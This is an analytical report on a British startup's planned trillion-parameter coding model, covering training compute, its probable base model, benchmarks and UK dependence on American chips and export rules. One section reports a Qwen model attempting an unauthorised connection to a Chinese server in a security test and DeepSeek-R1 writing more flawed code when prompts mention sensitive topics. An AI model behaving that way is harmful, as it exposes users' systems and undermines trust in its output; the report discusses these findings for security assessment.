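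The router can also send few or no tokens to some of the copied experts. A copy that receives none isn't corrected during training, so it remains a duplicate that takes up memory and adds nothing. Developers guard against this by adjusting the router to favour underused experts. In very large models, uneven use can stop training altogether. *Intern S1 Pro Scientific Multimodal Foundation Model at Trillion Scale* describes how chips holding heavily used experts can run out of memory, which developers have usually avoided by dividing up the work in a safer but slower way. Cosine was therefore sensible to make router stability one of its pilot tests.

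The Amazon results are only a rough guide to Cosine's chances. Lumen Sovereign would be about 77 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. The Amazon method also leaves the number of active parameters unchanged, whereas Cosine wants to raise it by sending each token to more experts, making the experts wider or adding layers. It has not said which. Dwivedi and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling an MoE's width partway through training cut the training cost by up to 35%, so the idea has some support. But every extra active parameter increases the compute needed for each training token, and Cosine has a fixed number of GPU-hours.

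### How far 500,000 GPU-hours go

Cosine's grant is equivalent to about 93 hours on the whole of Isambard-AI. Each of the machine's chips can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the peak is a good result for a large model. The grant then provides

500,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 operations.

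A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. With 49.2 billion active parameters, each token takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, so the whole grant would cover 2.4 trillion tokens and leave nothing for post-training.

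The result depends on how well Cosine uses the chips. The last column of the table assumes that the third of the computing time reserved for software engineering goes to post-training.

| Arithmetic and share of peak speed | Operations | Tokens, using the whole grant | Tokens, using two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 25% | 4.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 16-bit, 40% | 7.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
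| 16-bit, 50% | 8.9 × 10^23 | 3.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 8-bit, 30% | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.6 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

The 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast but less precise, and keeping training stable with it takes some skill. DeepSeek used it heavily to train V3, which needed about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on similar chips. Cosine would train on about 2.1 trillion tokens at that pace, after adjusting for Lumen Sovereign's larger number of active parameters. DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at this, so matching their pace would be an achievement.

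These calculations leave out failed runs and the pilots, which would reduce the total. Any computing time Cosine has obtained elsewhere would raise it. A second grant of the same size would double every figure. Cosine would also process more tokens if it did part of the training before enlarging the model.

For comparison, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so its pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times Cosine's whole grant. The leading American companies use much more. Estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, or 30 times the grant, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at around 5 × 10^26, or 700 times. Developers rarely publish such figures, but the best models of late 2026 probably took even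 more.

Cosine could train a trillion-parameter model from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens. This would give the model some grammar, many facts and a fair amount of programming ability, but it is less than a sixth of the text used to train Kimi K2. Even if upcycling saved the full 32%, the grant would cover only about 3.5 trillion tokens. Lumen Sovereign can compete with current models only if it gets most of its ability from an existing model that was much more expensive to train.

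Post-training needs less compute. Suppose the model reads and writes 100,000 tokens in each attempt at a programming task. Generating them might take one chip about 200 seconds and learning from the attempt about another 75, since generation uses a chip much less efficiently than training. On those rough assumptions, 100,000 GPU-hours would allow over a million attempts, such as 64 tries at each of 20,000 tasks. That is enough to make a good base model noticeably better at programming, provided Cosine has 20,000 good tasks.

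### Where the starting weights come from

In June, IT Brief UK reported that Cosine would develop Lumen Sovereign from its own datasets, "rather than adapted from an existing open-source checkpoint". Tech.eu used nearly the same words and added that the datasets covered every stage, including pre-training. The Next Web and FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* both described the model as "built from scratch". The wording is so similar that it probably came from a statement Cosine sent to reporters.

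Cosine's announcement does not include this claim, and its technical terms suggest instead that the company started from an already trained model. Upcycling means enlarging a model that has already had some training, and continued pre-training needs existing weights. "Instruction recovery" is the strongest clue, because a model can recover only an ability it had before. The term suggests that the starting weights came from a finished model that already followed instructions.

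Both accounts could be true if Cosine trained a smaller MoE from random numbers, taught it to follow instructions and then enlarged it, much as Amazon's researchers did. Cosine could have copied the "known-good" architecture from a published design without using anyone else's weights. But training the smaller model would have used some of the same 500,000 GPU-hours, or computing that Cosine has not mentioned, and the finished model would be weak for its size. A large earlier training run is unlikely, because Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, told Nvidia in June that his company had the people, data and infrastructure, but "the thing we've never had is this level of compute."

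Cosine more likely started from another developer's open-weight model, though nothing it has published confirms this or rules it out. A reporter might also have misunderstood a narrower claim. Cosine could fairly say the model is "not fine-tuned from an open-source model" if it adds hundreds of billions of parameters and trains them on over a trillion tokens, because that goes well beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

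Cosine has used a Chinese model before. Its current coding model, Lumen Outpost, is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026) openly acknowledges, with thanks to Moonshot. Cosine made it using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 7,000 by 7,000 weights, or 49 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables of 7,000 by 16, or 224,000 numbers in all, and add their product to the original. Cosine then merged the corrections into Kimi's weights. Startups Magazine wrote that Cosine "builds and owns its models", which overstates how much of Lumen Outpost is Cosine's own work.

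However, Kimi K2.6 does not fit the plan for Lumen Sovereign. It already has a trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, so Cosine would have to remove experts to reach 192 or 256. Several other open-weight models could fit, and the published numbers are not enough to narrow them down to one.

Cursor, an American coding company, has confirmed that its Composer 2.5 model is built on Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied reports that about a quarter of the computing in Composer 2.5 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor. If Lumen Sovereign's starting model took as much computing as Kimi K2, Cosine would contribute less than a fifth of the total. Cosine's contribution would also fall below the EU's one-third guideline, so the European Commission might not treat Cosine as the developer of a new general-purpose model.

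### Why the origin matters

Buyers worry most about what an outside developer may have put into the weights, deliberately or by accident. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), US senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds told the director of national intelligence that researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, had seen a Qwen model attempt an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The senators added that the finding "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior".

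A model only calculates the next token, so it cannot contact anybody without software that runs the commands it writes. A coding agent has such software. The attempt could have an innocent cause, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese code may have learned to download software from a Chinese server, just as one trained on American code might try an American server. On an air-gapped network the connection would fail. But if the model wrote the same address into a program and nobody noticed, the program could try to connect later, when run on a computer with internet access.

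Another risk is that a model writes worse code in some situations than in others. The American security company CrowdStrike found this in DeepSeek-R1 (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*). Its researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. When they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with severe flaws rose from about 19% to 27.2% (also reported in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically*). In another test, the model built a complete website with password storage and an administrator's page but left out any check on who was logged in, so anybody could open the page and read users' data.

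This may well have been an unintended effect of training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese censorship rules. An engineer at Babcock would have little reason to mention Tibet, but the experiment shows that an irrelevant detail in a prompt can change how secure the code is.

Upcycling carries over such faults because each new expert starts as a copy of an old one. Further training might weaken them, but only by chance unless the new data covers the same situation. Cosine could examine its starting model more thoroughly if it had the original training data, but open-weight developers rarely publish theirs. Moonshot has not disclosed how Kimi K2.6's data and methods differ from those of its predecessors, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4, falls just behind*.

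A foreign base model can still be usable, because once Cosine has the weights, the original developer cannot change them, and Cosine can test them for as long as it likes. But defence customers need to know which base model Cosine used, because security researchers report faults in specific models. If Cohere or CrowdStrike found a fault in a particular version of Qwen or DeepSeek, a contractor that didn't know the base model could not tell whether its copy of Lumen Sovereign might have the same fault. Cosine may have told its coalition partners privately which model it used.

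### What the existing Lumen models can do

Cosine has tested Lumen Outpost on three of its own benchmarks, and the published results give some idea of the company's skill at post-training. One of them, Niche-Bench, covers 13 programming languages, including several that general models handle badly, and counts a task as solved if any of three attempts works. According to Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost*, the model scored 53.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and led or tied in nine of the languages.

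The most useful comparison is between Lumen Outpost and Kimi K2.6, because the difference between them is Cosine's own work. Cosine's *New Lumen Outpost is live* reports an 11.6-point gain over Kimi on Niche-Bench, which means Kimi scored about 42%. In Java, a very common language, Lumen Outpost solved 76.5% of tasks, against 63.6% for Kimi and 72.0% for GPT-5.5. These are large gains for a LoRA correction, and they support Cosine's argument that specialised training helps with neglected languages.

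The other benchmarks measure style more than ability. On Slop-Bench, which penalises duplicated and needlessly complicated code, Lumen Outpost scored 25.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Vibe-Bench, which tests whether a coding agent reports its work briefly and accurately, Cosine raised Kimi's score from 22.7% to 29.4%, still below GPT-5.5's. Cosine calculated that Lumen Outpost was more than three times as cost-efficient as GPT-5.5, mainly because Lumen Outpost's output tokens are cheap.

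Cosine wrote the benchmarks and trained the model to do well at the same kinds of task, which favours its product even if nobody cheated. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5. Cosine's announcement lists COBOL, ABAP, Fortran and Verilog among the specialised languages but not Ada, an omission that may matter to defence customers.

For Lumen Sovereign, the results suggest that Cosine knows how to improve a strong model for programming, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can enlarge one. A LoRA correction is small, whereas upcycling to a trillion parameters changes nearly everything about the model, and a mistake could make it worse at tasks it already handled.

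### A model openly built on Qwen

Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, has taken a similar route and been much more open about it. In 2026, it worked with researchers from Imperial College London to develop Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues say they started from Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and had no control over the data Alibaba used to train it.

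The company continued training all of Qwen's weights for three weeks without enlarging the model, and spent less than $450,000 on computing. It never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips available. If all 368 had run for the full three weeks, they would have done about as much arithmetic as 420,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Cosine's grant is therefore at least comparable to the computing used in the final training run of a successful model.

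However, the final run was a very small part of the cost. Chen and colleagues estimate the total at about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The team had up to 36 engineers and scientists. Cosine has raised $8 million in total, so it will have to work much more cheaply or rely on what it learned from earlier Lumen models.

A model often loses old skills while learning new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access to* explains the Imperial team's simple remedy. The team trained the model hard on the new tasks, then averaged its weights with the original ones. If a weight started at 0.20 and training moved it to 0.30, an equal blend would set it to 0.25. The blended model keeps most of its old and new skills. Cosine could do the same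 by blending its trained model with the enlarged one as it stood just after the copying, since the two would have the same shape.

Thomson averaged 78.5% across the company's tests, compared with 73.0% for Qwen and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. Much of the gain over Qwen came from a few areas, including long documents, where the score rose from 53.0% to 75.3%, and political neutrality, where it rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. The coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, compared with 66.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters chose the tests with its own customers in mind, and a software company would have ranked the models very differently.

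Thomson is good evidence that a company outside the few leading developers can bring an open-weight model close to the frontier in its own field. The fall in coding shows that an average can easily hide a weakness. Cosine would face the opposite risk, because training a model mainly on code might make it worse at the reading and judgement the banks want.

### The release date and the frontier

Cosine originally aimed to deliver Lumen Sovereign in late 2026. It now plans to give coalition members early access in the fourth quarter of 2026 and launch commercially in the first quarter of 2027. A slip of up to three months is minor for a first attempt at a trillion-parameter model. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* also describes a second version with 200 billion parameters, which should be much easier for customers to run. Cosine has not said how it will make this smaller version. If it needs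 its own training run, less computing time will be left for the larger one.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* raised doubts about whether Cosine had the staff and computing power for a frontier model. The calculations above support the doubts about computing power if Cosine trains a model from scratch, but much less if it improves an existing one. Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Pullen had said two months earlier that his company already had people who knew how to do the work, and Lumen Outpost is evidence that they are good at post-training. But very few people have kept a trillion-parameter training run stable, and Cosine has published nothing to show that its staff have.

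A trillion parameters would not be enough to put Lumen Sovereign at the frontier. Govrin reports in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. Lumen Sovereign would be about a third of that size, and Cosine has far less computing time for training than Moonshot.

If it starts from a strong model, Cosine could plausibly match the best models on old programming languages and on the kinds of code its customers use. It says it has already done so once. It is unlikely to match them across all tasks, because the leading companies use hundreds of times as much computing power on their models and improve them every few months. "Frontier" would then be a fair description of Lumen Sovereign for some programming work, but not overall.

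As of early December, Cosine does not appear to have published any test results for Lumen Sovereign. The most informative test would compare it with the smaller model it was built from, since a trillion-parameter model that is barely better would cost customers more to run for little benefit. Coalition members with early access could also test it against Kimi K3 and other free models on private code that no developer has trained on.

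## Which foreign chips and software the model depends on

Almost everything inside Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on the edge of Bristol, came from abroad. In October 2023, the University of Bristol chose HPE, an American company, to build it, according to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods in *Isambard-AI* (2024). The hardware and its prefabricated data centre cost over £200 million, and the university expected them to last five or six years.

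### The suppliers behind Isambard-AI

| Part | Supplier | Who has legal power over it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets, cooling, network and main storage | HPE | United States | Dell (US), Bull (France) |
| AI chip | Nvidia | United States | AMD (US), Huawei (China) |
| Design of the companion processor's cores | Arm | Britain, and the US for American technology | Intel and AMD (US) |
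| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan, and the US through export rules | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly SK Hynix | South Korea, and the US through export rules | Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, and the US for American parts | None for the most advanced machines |
| Programming software | Nvidia's CUDA | United States | AMD's ROCm (US) |

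HPE is the easiest of these companies to replace. The French company Bull built JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer, in Germany, so Britain could buy its next machine from Bull. But JUPITER uses the same Nvidia chips as Isambard-AI. According to Hazell, Dell built Zenith, the newest public AI machine in Cambridge, with AMD chips. This combination avoids HPE and Nvidia but still leaves Britain with two American suppliers.

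Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips combines two processors. One is a GPU, which does thousands of calculations at once and handles nearly all the arithmetic in training. The other, called Grace, prepares data and runs ordinary programs. Grace uses cores designed by Arm, which is based in Cambridge, though the Japanese company SoftBank owns nearly 90% of it.

The British government can refuse Arm an export licence. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its most advanced server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected London and Washington to refuse permission. Britain would find it much harder to pressure Nvidia this way, because Nvidia already has a long-term licence for Arm's technology. Nvidia's GPUs also work with Intel and AMD processors, so Arm's technology is the part of the chip Nvidia could most easily do without.

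TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but each factory has its own design rules, so Nvidia would have to rework and test a chip before moving it to another factory, which typically takes more than a year. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that prints the finest circuits, and an American subsidiary of ASML supplies the light sources. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China.

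### Why CUDA is hard to replace

CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools for its GPUs. Engineers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free framework in which multiplying two tables of numbers takes one line of code. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes this instruction to a CUDA library, which selects a kernel, a small program that Nvidia has tuned for that chip. A good kernel can run several times faster than a careless one, and Nvidia and its users have been improving their kernels since 2007.

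ROCm, AMD's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is mostly open source and works with PyTorch. Switching from Nvidia is still difficult because a developer may have built custom kernels and monitoring tools for its chips, and may have years of experience with how they fail. Nvidia also gives away software for larger jobs. Two British start-ups that received time on Isambard-AI use it, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Cursive spreads its training across many chips with Megatron-LM, and Doubleword builds on Dynamo, which helps to run finished models.

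Meta has shown that a company with enough engineers can switch. It trains dozens of models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training penalties differ by no more than 0.3%. The AMD machines failed often at first, and Meta had to build some of the monitoring that Nvidia users already have, but it more than halved the failure rate from its peak. A company as small as Cosine could hardly do all this in the middle of a training run. Moving a finished model to AMD chips is much easier, because running a model needs fewer kinds of calculation than training one.

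Buying from AMD would protect Britain against high prices or shortages at Nvidia, but not against the US government. Huawei's chips would in theory protect it against the US government, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A British defence contractor would also have trouble persuading a security officer to accept Chinese chips.

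Some of the other software is less of a concern because Bristol's engineers could maintain it without HPE, though they would have more work to do. HPE has published the system that manages Isambard-AI under an open-source licence, and the programs that schedule users' jobs are also open source.

### How American export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan

The United States claims the power to block the sale of a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Bristol if the manufacturer used certain American software or equipment. It claims this power under its foreign direct product rule. Nearly every advanced chip falls under the rule, because engineers design chips with software from American companies such as Synopsys and factories make them with American machines.

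In 2020, the US government extended the rule to chips designed by Huawei. In response, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its biggest customers, even though it is a Taiwanese company with no American owner.

For AI chips, the strictest controls depend mainly on speed. Regulators multiply the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. For Isambard-AI's chips, using 16-bit arithmetic, the score is

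989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

more than three times the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip falls into the top category. Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the buyer.

At present, British buyers usually don't need an American export licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. Companies need one anywhere in the world if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). A Chinese company's London subsidiary would therefore need a licence, but BAE or the University of Bristol would not.

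This could change quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required export licences for nearly every country, with generous exceptions for Britain and 17 other allies. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the administration had not formally rescinded it. Officials could therefore start enforcing the existing rule, though Britain would keep its exceptions unless they changed the text.

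The same rule also covered some model weights produced outside the United States if the model was trained on chips made with American technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Lumen Sovereign would have fallen well below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which is more than 100 times what Cosine's grant provides. The rule also exempted open-weight models and made an exception for companies in some allied countries. Even so, the rule shows that the US government is willing to claim power over a model trained in Britain by British engineers because of the chips they used.

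In November 2026 the US Commerce Department published newer, interim rules meant to stop certain foreign users from getting computing power over the internet through American technology in other countries. Nvidia warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). The rules concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but Nvidia plans to apply them to GPU servers worldwide (Dylan Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A British company that rents out Nvidia chips may therefore have to check its clients more carefully, even where American law does not require it.

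### Buying, repairing, updating and running

If American suppliers stopped serving Britain, Isambard-AI would keep working the next morning. Different parts of the dependence matter over different periods.

Purchases would stop at once, but this would do little damage in the first year because Cosine could still use the chips already in Bristol, though competitors abroad would be buying faster ones. The damage would become severe around 2030, when Isambard-AI reaches the end of its expected life and the government plans to open a larger machine. A customer still waiting for servers it had ordered to run Lumen Sovereign would be affected much sooner.

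Repairs would become a problem within months. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta's engineers report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers during a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Roughly a third came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is one such fault a year for every 30 GPUs, or about 180 a year on a machine the size of Isambard-AI.

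Engineers can clear some of these faults by restarting the server. If every fault required a new chip, Isambard-AI would lose about 3% of its chips a year. Each server contains four chips, so if one failed chip put the whole server out of use, the machine could lose up to 13% of its capacity in the first year. Engineers could reduce this loss by combining working parts from broken servers. Isambard-AI's chips may fail more or less often than Meta's.

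Relying on outside support can delay repairs even in normal times. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on a cluster of new AI hardware, reports that once the operators had automated most of their recovery from faults, the biggest cause of repair delays was the schedule of the outside company that serviced the chips. Keeping spare chips in Bristol would help a good deal, and Britain could buy them while sales are unrestricted.

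Losing Nvidia's software updates would have a slower effect. The updates fix security flaws and add support for new kinds of model. Bristol's team planned to upgrade Isambard-AI's software quickly and often to keep up with AI research, so old drivers would gradually become a handicap. They would also make the machine less secure, because many outside researchers log in over the internet and an attacker could exploit a flaw that Nvidia had fixed elsewhere. Outside attackers pose less of a risk to an air-gapped site.

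Chips already installed depend on Nvidia least. Running CUDA does not require Nvidia's permission each time, and in August 2025 Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors, after Chinese regulators questioned the company. Outsiders cannot fully verify this denial because Nvidia keeps much of the chips' firmware (their low-level software) secret.

The legal position is less secure than the technical one. According to Crowell & Moring, American officials issued guidance that allowed legitimate data centres to keep using and servicing their installed chips "until further notice". The guidance concerned companies with Chinese and similar parents, but it implies that officials think they have the power to forbid such use. They would have no obvious way to make the University of Bristol switch off a machine it owns, but HPE and Nvidia would have to obey an order to stop supporting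 it.

### Proposals to track or disable chips

American politicians want to know where exported AI chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. By 9 December 2026, the House of Representatives had put three export-control bills into its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act matters more for Britain because it would also apply to chips sold to allies.

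The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the chip security provisions, contains the most detail, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a security mechanism for AI data-centre chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether somebody had illegally diverted the chips. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions, so Britain might get lighter ones than Malaysia.

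Companies could meet the requirement by letting inspectors visit the site and count the chips, or by having a trusted company certify regularly that none were missing. A chip could also exchange signals with a server at a known location. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres. Network delays make the estimate less precise, and smugglers may find ways to fake the signals.

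Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

An air-gapped server cannot exchange signals with an outside computer, so a British defence contractor would need inspections or certificates, and might not welcome either. The June text would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. If the server were on a secret site, a foreign government would then know how many AI chips the site had. Britain normally chooses which secrets it shares with the United States, including far more sensitive ones.

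The June text does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it doesn't forbid them either. The Secretary would have to study stronger measures within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. An earlier Senate version went further by calling for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The centre, a Washington policy group, objected that hackers could turn such a mechanism against allies who buy the same chips. This is the best argument against disabling chips remotely, because a kill switch that works only for the US government would be very hard to build.

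Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia has since 30 November required cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The requirement appears to cover a commercial cloud company like Nscale but not a university supercomputer or a bank's own server.

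### Data held by American cloud companies

A customer that rents computing from an American company also has to consider the CLOUD Act. The Act applies to data in the company's "possession, custody, or control", so it covers a file in London that Amazon's staff in Seattle can retrieve.

Under the Act, prosecutors need a warrant or another legal order connected to an investigation to obtain data. An agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since October 2022, gives companies an extra ground for objecting. If the customer is not American and handing over the data would break British law, the company can ask the court to cancel or change the order. The court weighs the two countries' interests, so the company may still lose.

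Encryption protects stored data well if only the customer has the key, because the cloud company can then hand over only scrambled text. A prompt is harder to protect while a model is processing it. Newer Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine, but the customer then has to trust Nvidia's design.

These rules do not affect Isambard-AI much, because the University of Bristol operates it and selling the machine does not give HPE control of the files. They would matter if a bank ran Lumen Sovereign on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers in London, because an American court could then order Amazon or Microsoft to produce the bank's prompts and possibly the model's weights. An air-gapped system avoids this even if an American company supplied all the equipment, as long as the supplier has no access to it.

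### What a customer needs to run the model air-gapped

In City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*, Cosine describes an option for customers to run Lumen Sovereign entirely within their own systems. The main expense for these customers is memory. A trillion parameters stored at eight bits (one byte) each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB of fast memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB.

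Developers can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

| Version of the model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 16 | 256 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 128 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 64 GB |
| 200 billion parameters | 8 | 200 GB | 2 | 82 GB |
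| 200 billion parameters | 4 | 100 GB | 1 | 41 GB |

The leftover memory limits how many people can use the model at once. For every token it reads, the model stores some numbers in each layer so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every new word. Cosine has not published these details, but suppose the model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each. A full-length input of 256,000 tokens would then take up

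60 × 2,048 × 256,000 ≈ 31 GB.

An eight-chip server could handle about four such inputs at once, or around 50 inputs of 20,000 tokens each. These estimates don't allow for other working memory. A contractor with several hundred engineers would probably need several servers. The 200-billion-parameter version would be much cheaper, because one eight-chip server could run four copies of it.

In 2025 an eight-chip H200 server typically cost $300,000 to $500,000 and used about 10 kilowatts of power. The customer would want at least two servers, to test a new version of the model on one while staff used the other, and to keep working if one broke down. AMD's MI350X chip has 288 GB of memory, so four could hold the trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter.

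The customer also needs its own copy of the software, including the Nvidia driver, CUDA, an inference program such as the open-source vLLM, and the installation files for all of them, since nobody can download a missing file on an air-gapped network. It should have spare parts, staff who can rebuild the system from scratch, and a licence that outlasts its contract with Cosine.

With all this in place, the customer could run Lumen Sovereign for years without contacting Nvidia or Cosine. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, which signed Cosine's open letter, says in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* that secure sites and open-weight models can give businesses a lot of control. But if foreign companies keep the most capable models, he says, "you may have operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The same is true of chips, because a customer that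 owns its servers can keep working but will need a foreign supplier when it wants faster chips.

### The AI Hardware Plan

The government's answer is to help British companies design some of the chips. In June 2026 it published a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, summarised in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The largest item is £750 million for a national supercomputer, due in 2030, that will combine several types of chip, for example some for training and others for inference.

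Of the £750 million, the government set aside £400 million for new kinds of chip: £150 million for inference chips and £250 million for more specialised designs as they mature. The plan also includes £120 million to help British companies design and test chips, and £45 million to train engineers. The British Business Bank may invest up to £150 million in a separate fund for British hardware companies. Playground Global, an American investment firm, will run the fund.

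The £150 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market. The government sets the technical requirements beforehand, and the hardware has to outperform the best currently available. A new chip can cost tens of millions of pounds to develop before anyone can test it, so a guaranteed customer makes it easier for a company to raise money. The government risks waiting years for chips that arrive late or are no better than Nvidia's by then.

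At first it was unclear whether foreign companies could win the contracts. RCR Wireless News' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that the announcement referred to "innovative startups and British firms" without explaining whether these were the same companies. The government promised to buy the chips in summer 2026 but did not name the suppliers until 6 December, when it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Their hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, the group of public machines that includes Isambard-AI.

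Two days later, the government said in *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) that it had delivered more than £300 million of support for computing hardware in six months. If that total includes the three contracts, nearly half of it is for chips that the companies still have to supply.

### What British chip companies have delivered

Fractile and OLIX have so far had more success raising money than shipping chips, which is normal for companies of their age. Fractile raised $220 million in a round led by Accel, Factorial Funds and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail 'vote of confidence' in UK AI*. OLIX, founded in 2024, also raised $220 million in early 2026, and the Sovereign AI programme joined a further round in August. According to Sovereign AI (2026), OLIX is designing nearly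 the whole inference system as well as the chip. The government has also chosen Iris, a server from Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out that uses light to do calculations.

Neither Fractile nor OLIX appears to have a chip in ordinary commercial use. Narayan said the contracts would help the three companies get "their ideas out of the lab", which suggests most of the work is still ahead.

Without suitable factories in Britain, Fractile and OLIX will almost certainly have to manufacture their chips abroad. TSMC is the most likely choice, with Samsung and Intel as alternatives. Fractile plans to spend £100 million over three years, partly on a site in Bristol that will assemble its chips into complete systems and test them, according to Reuters' *UK chipmaker Fractile plans $136 million boost for AI chip production* (2026).

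A British chip made in Taiwan would still come under American export rules if it were fast enough and its makers used American software or machines. The US government could in principle cut off Fractile's supply from TSMC, as it cut off Huawei's. It has no evident reason to do this to an ally, and American investors in Fractile would lose money if it did. Even so, British chips would reduce Britain's dependence on Nvidia much more than its dependence on the United States.

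Graphcore, an earlier chip designer from Bristol, shows how hard it is to compete, even for a company with a working product. It sold AI processors made by TSMC and raised about $700 million, but most developers stayed with Nvidia, partly because their software already worked on Nvidia's chips. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than investors had put in.

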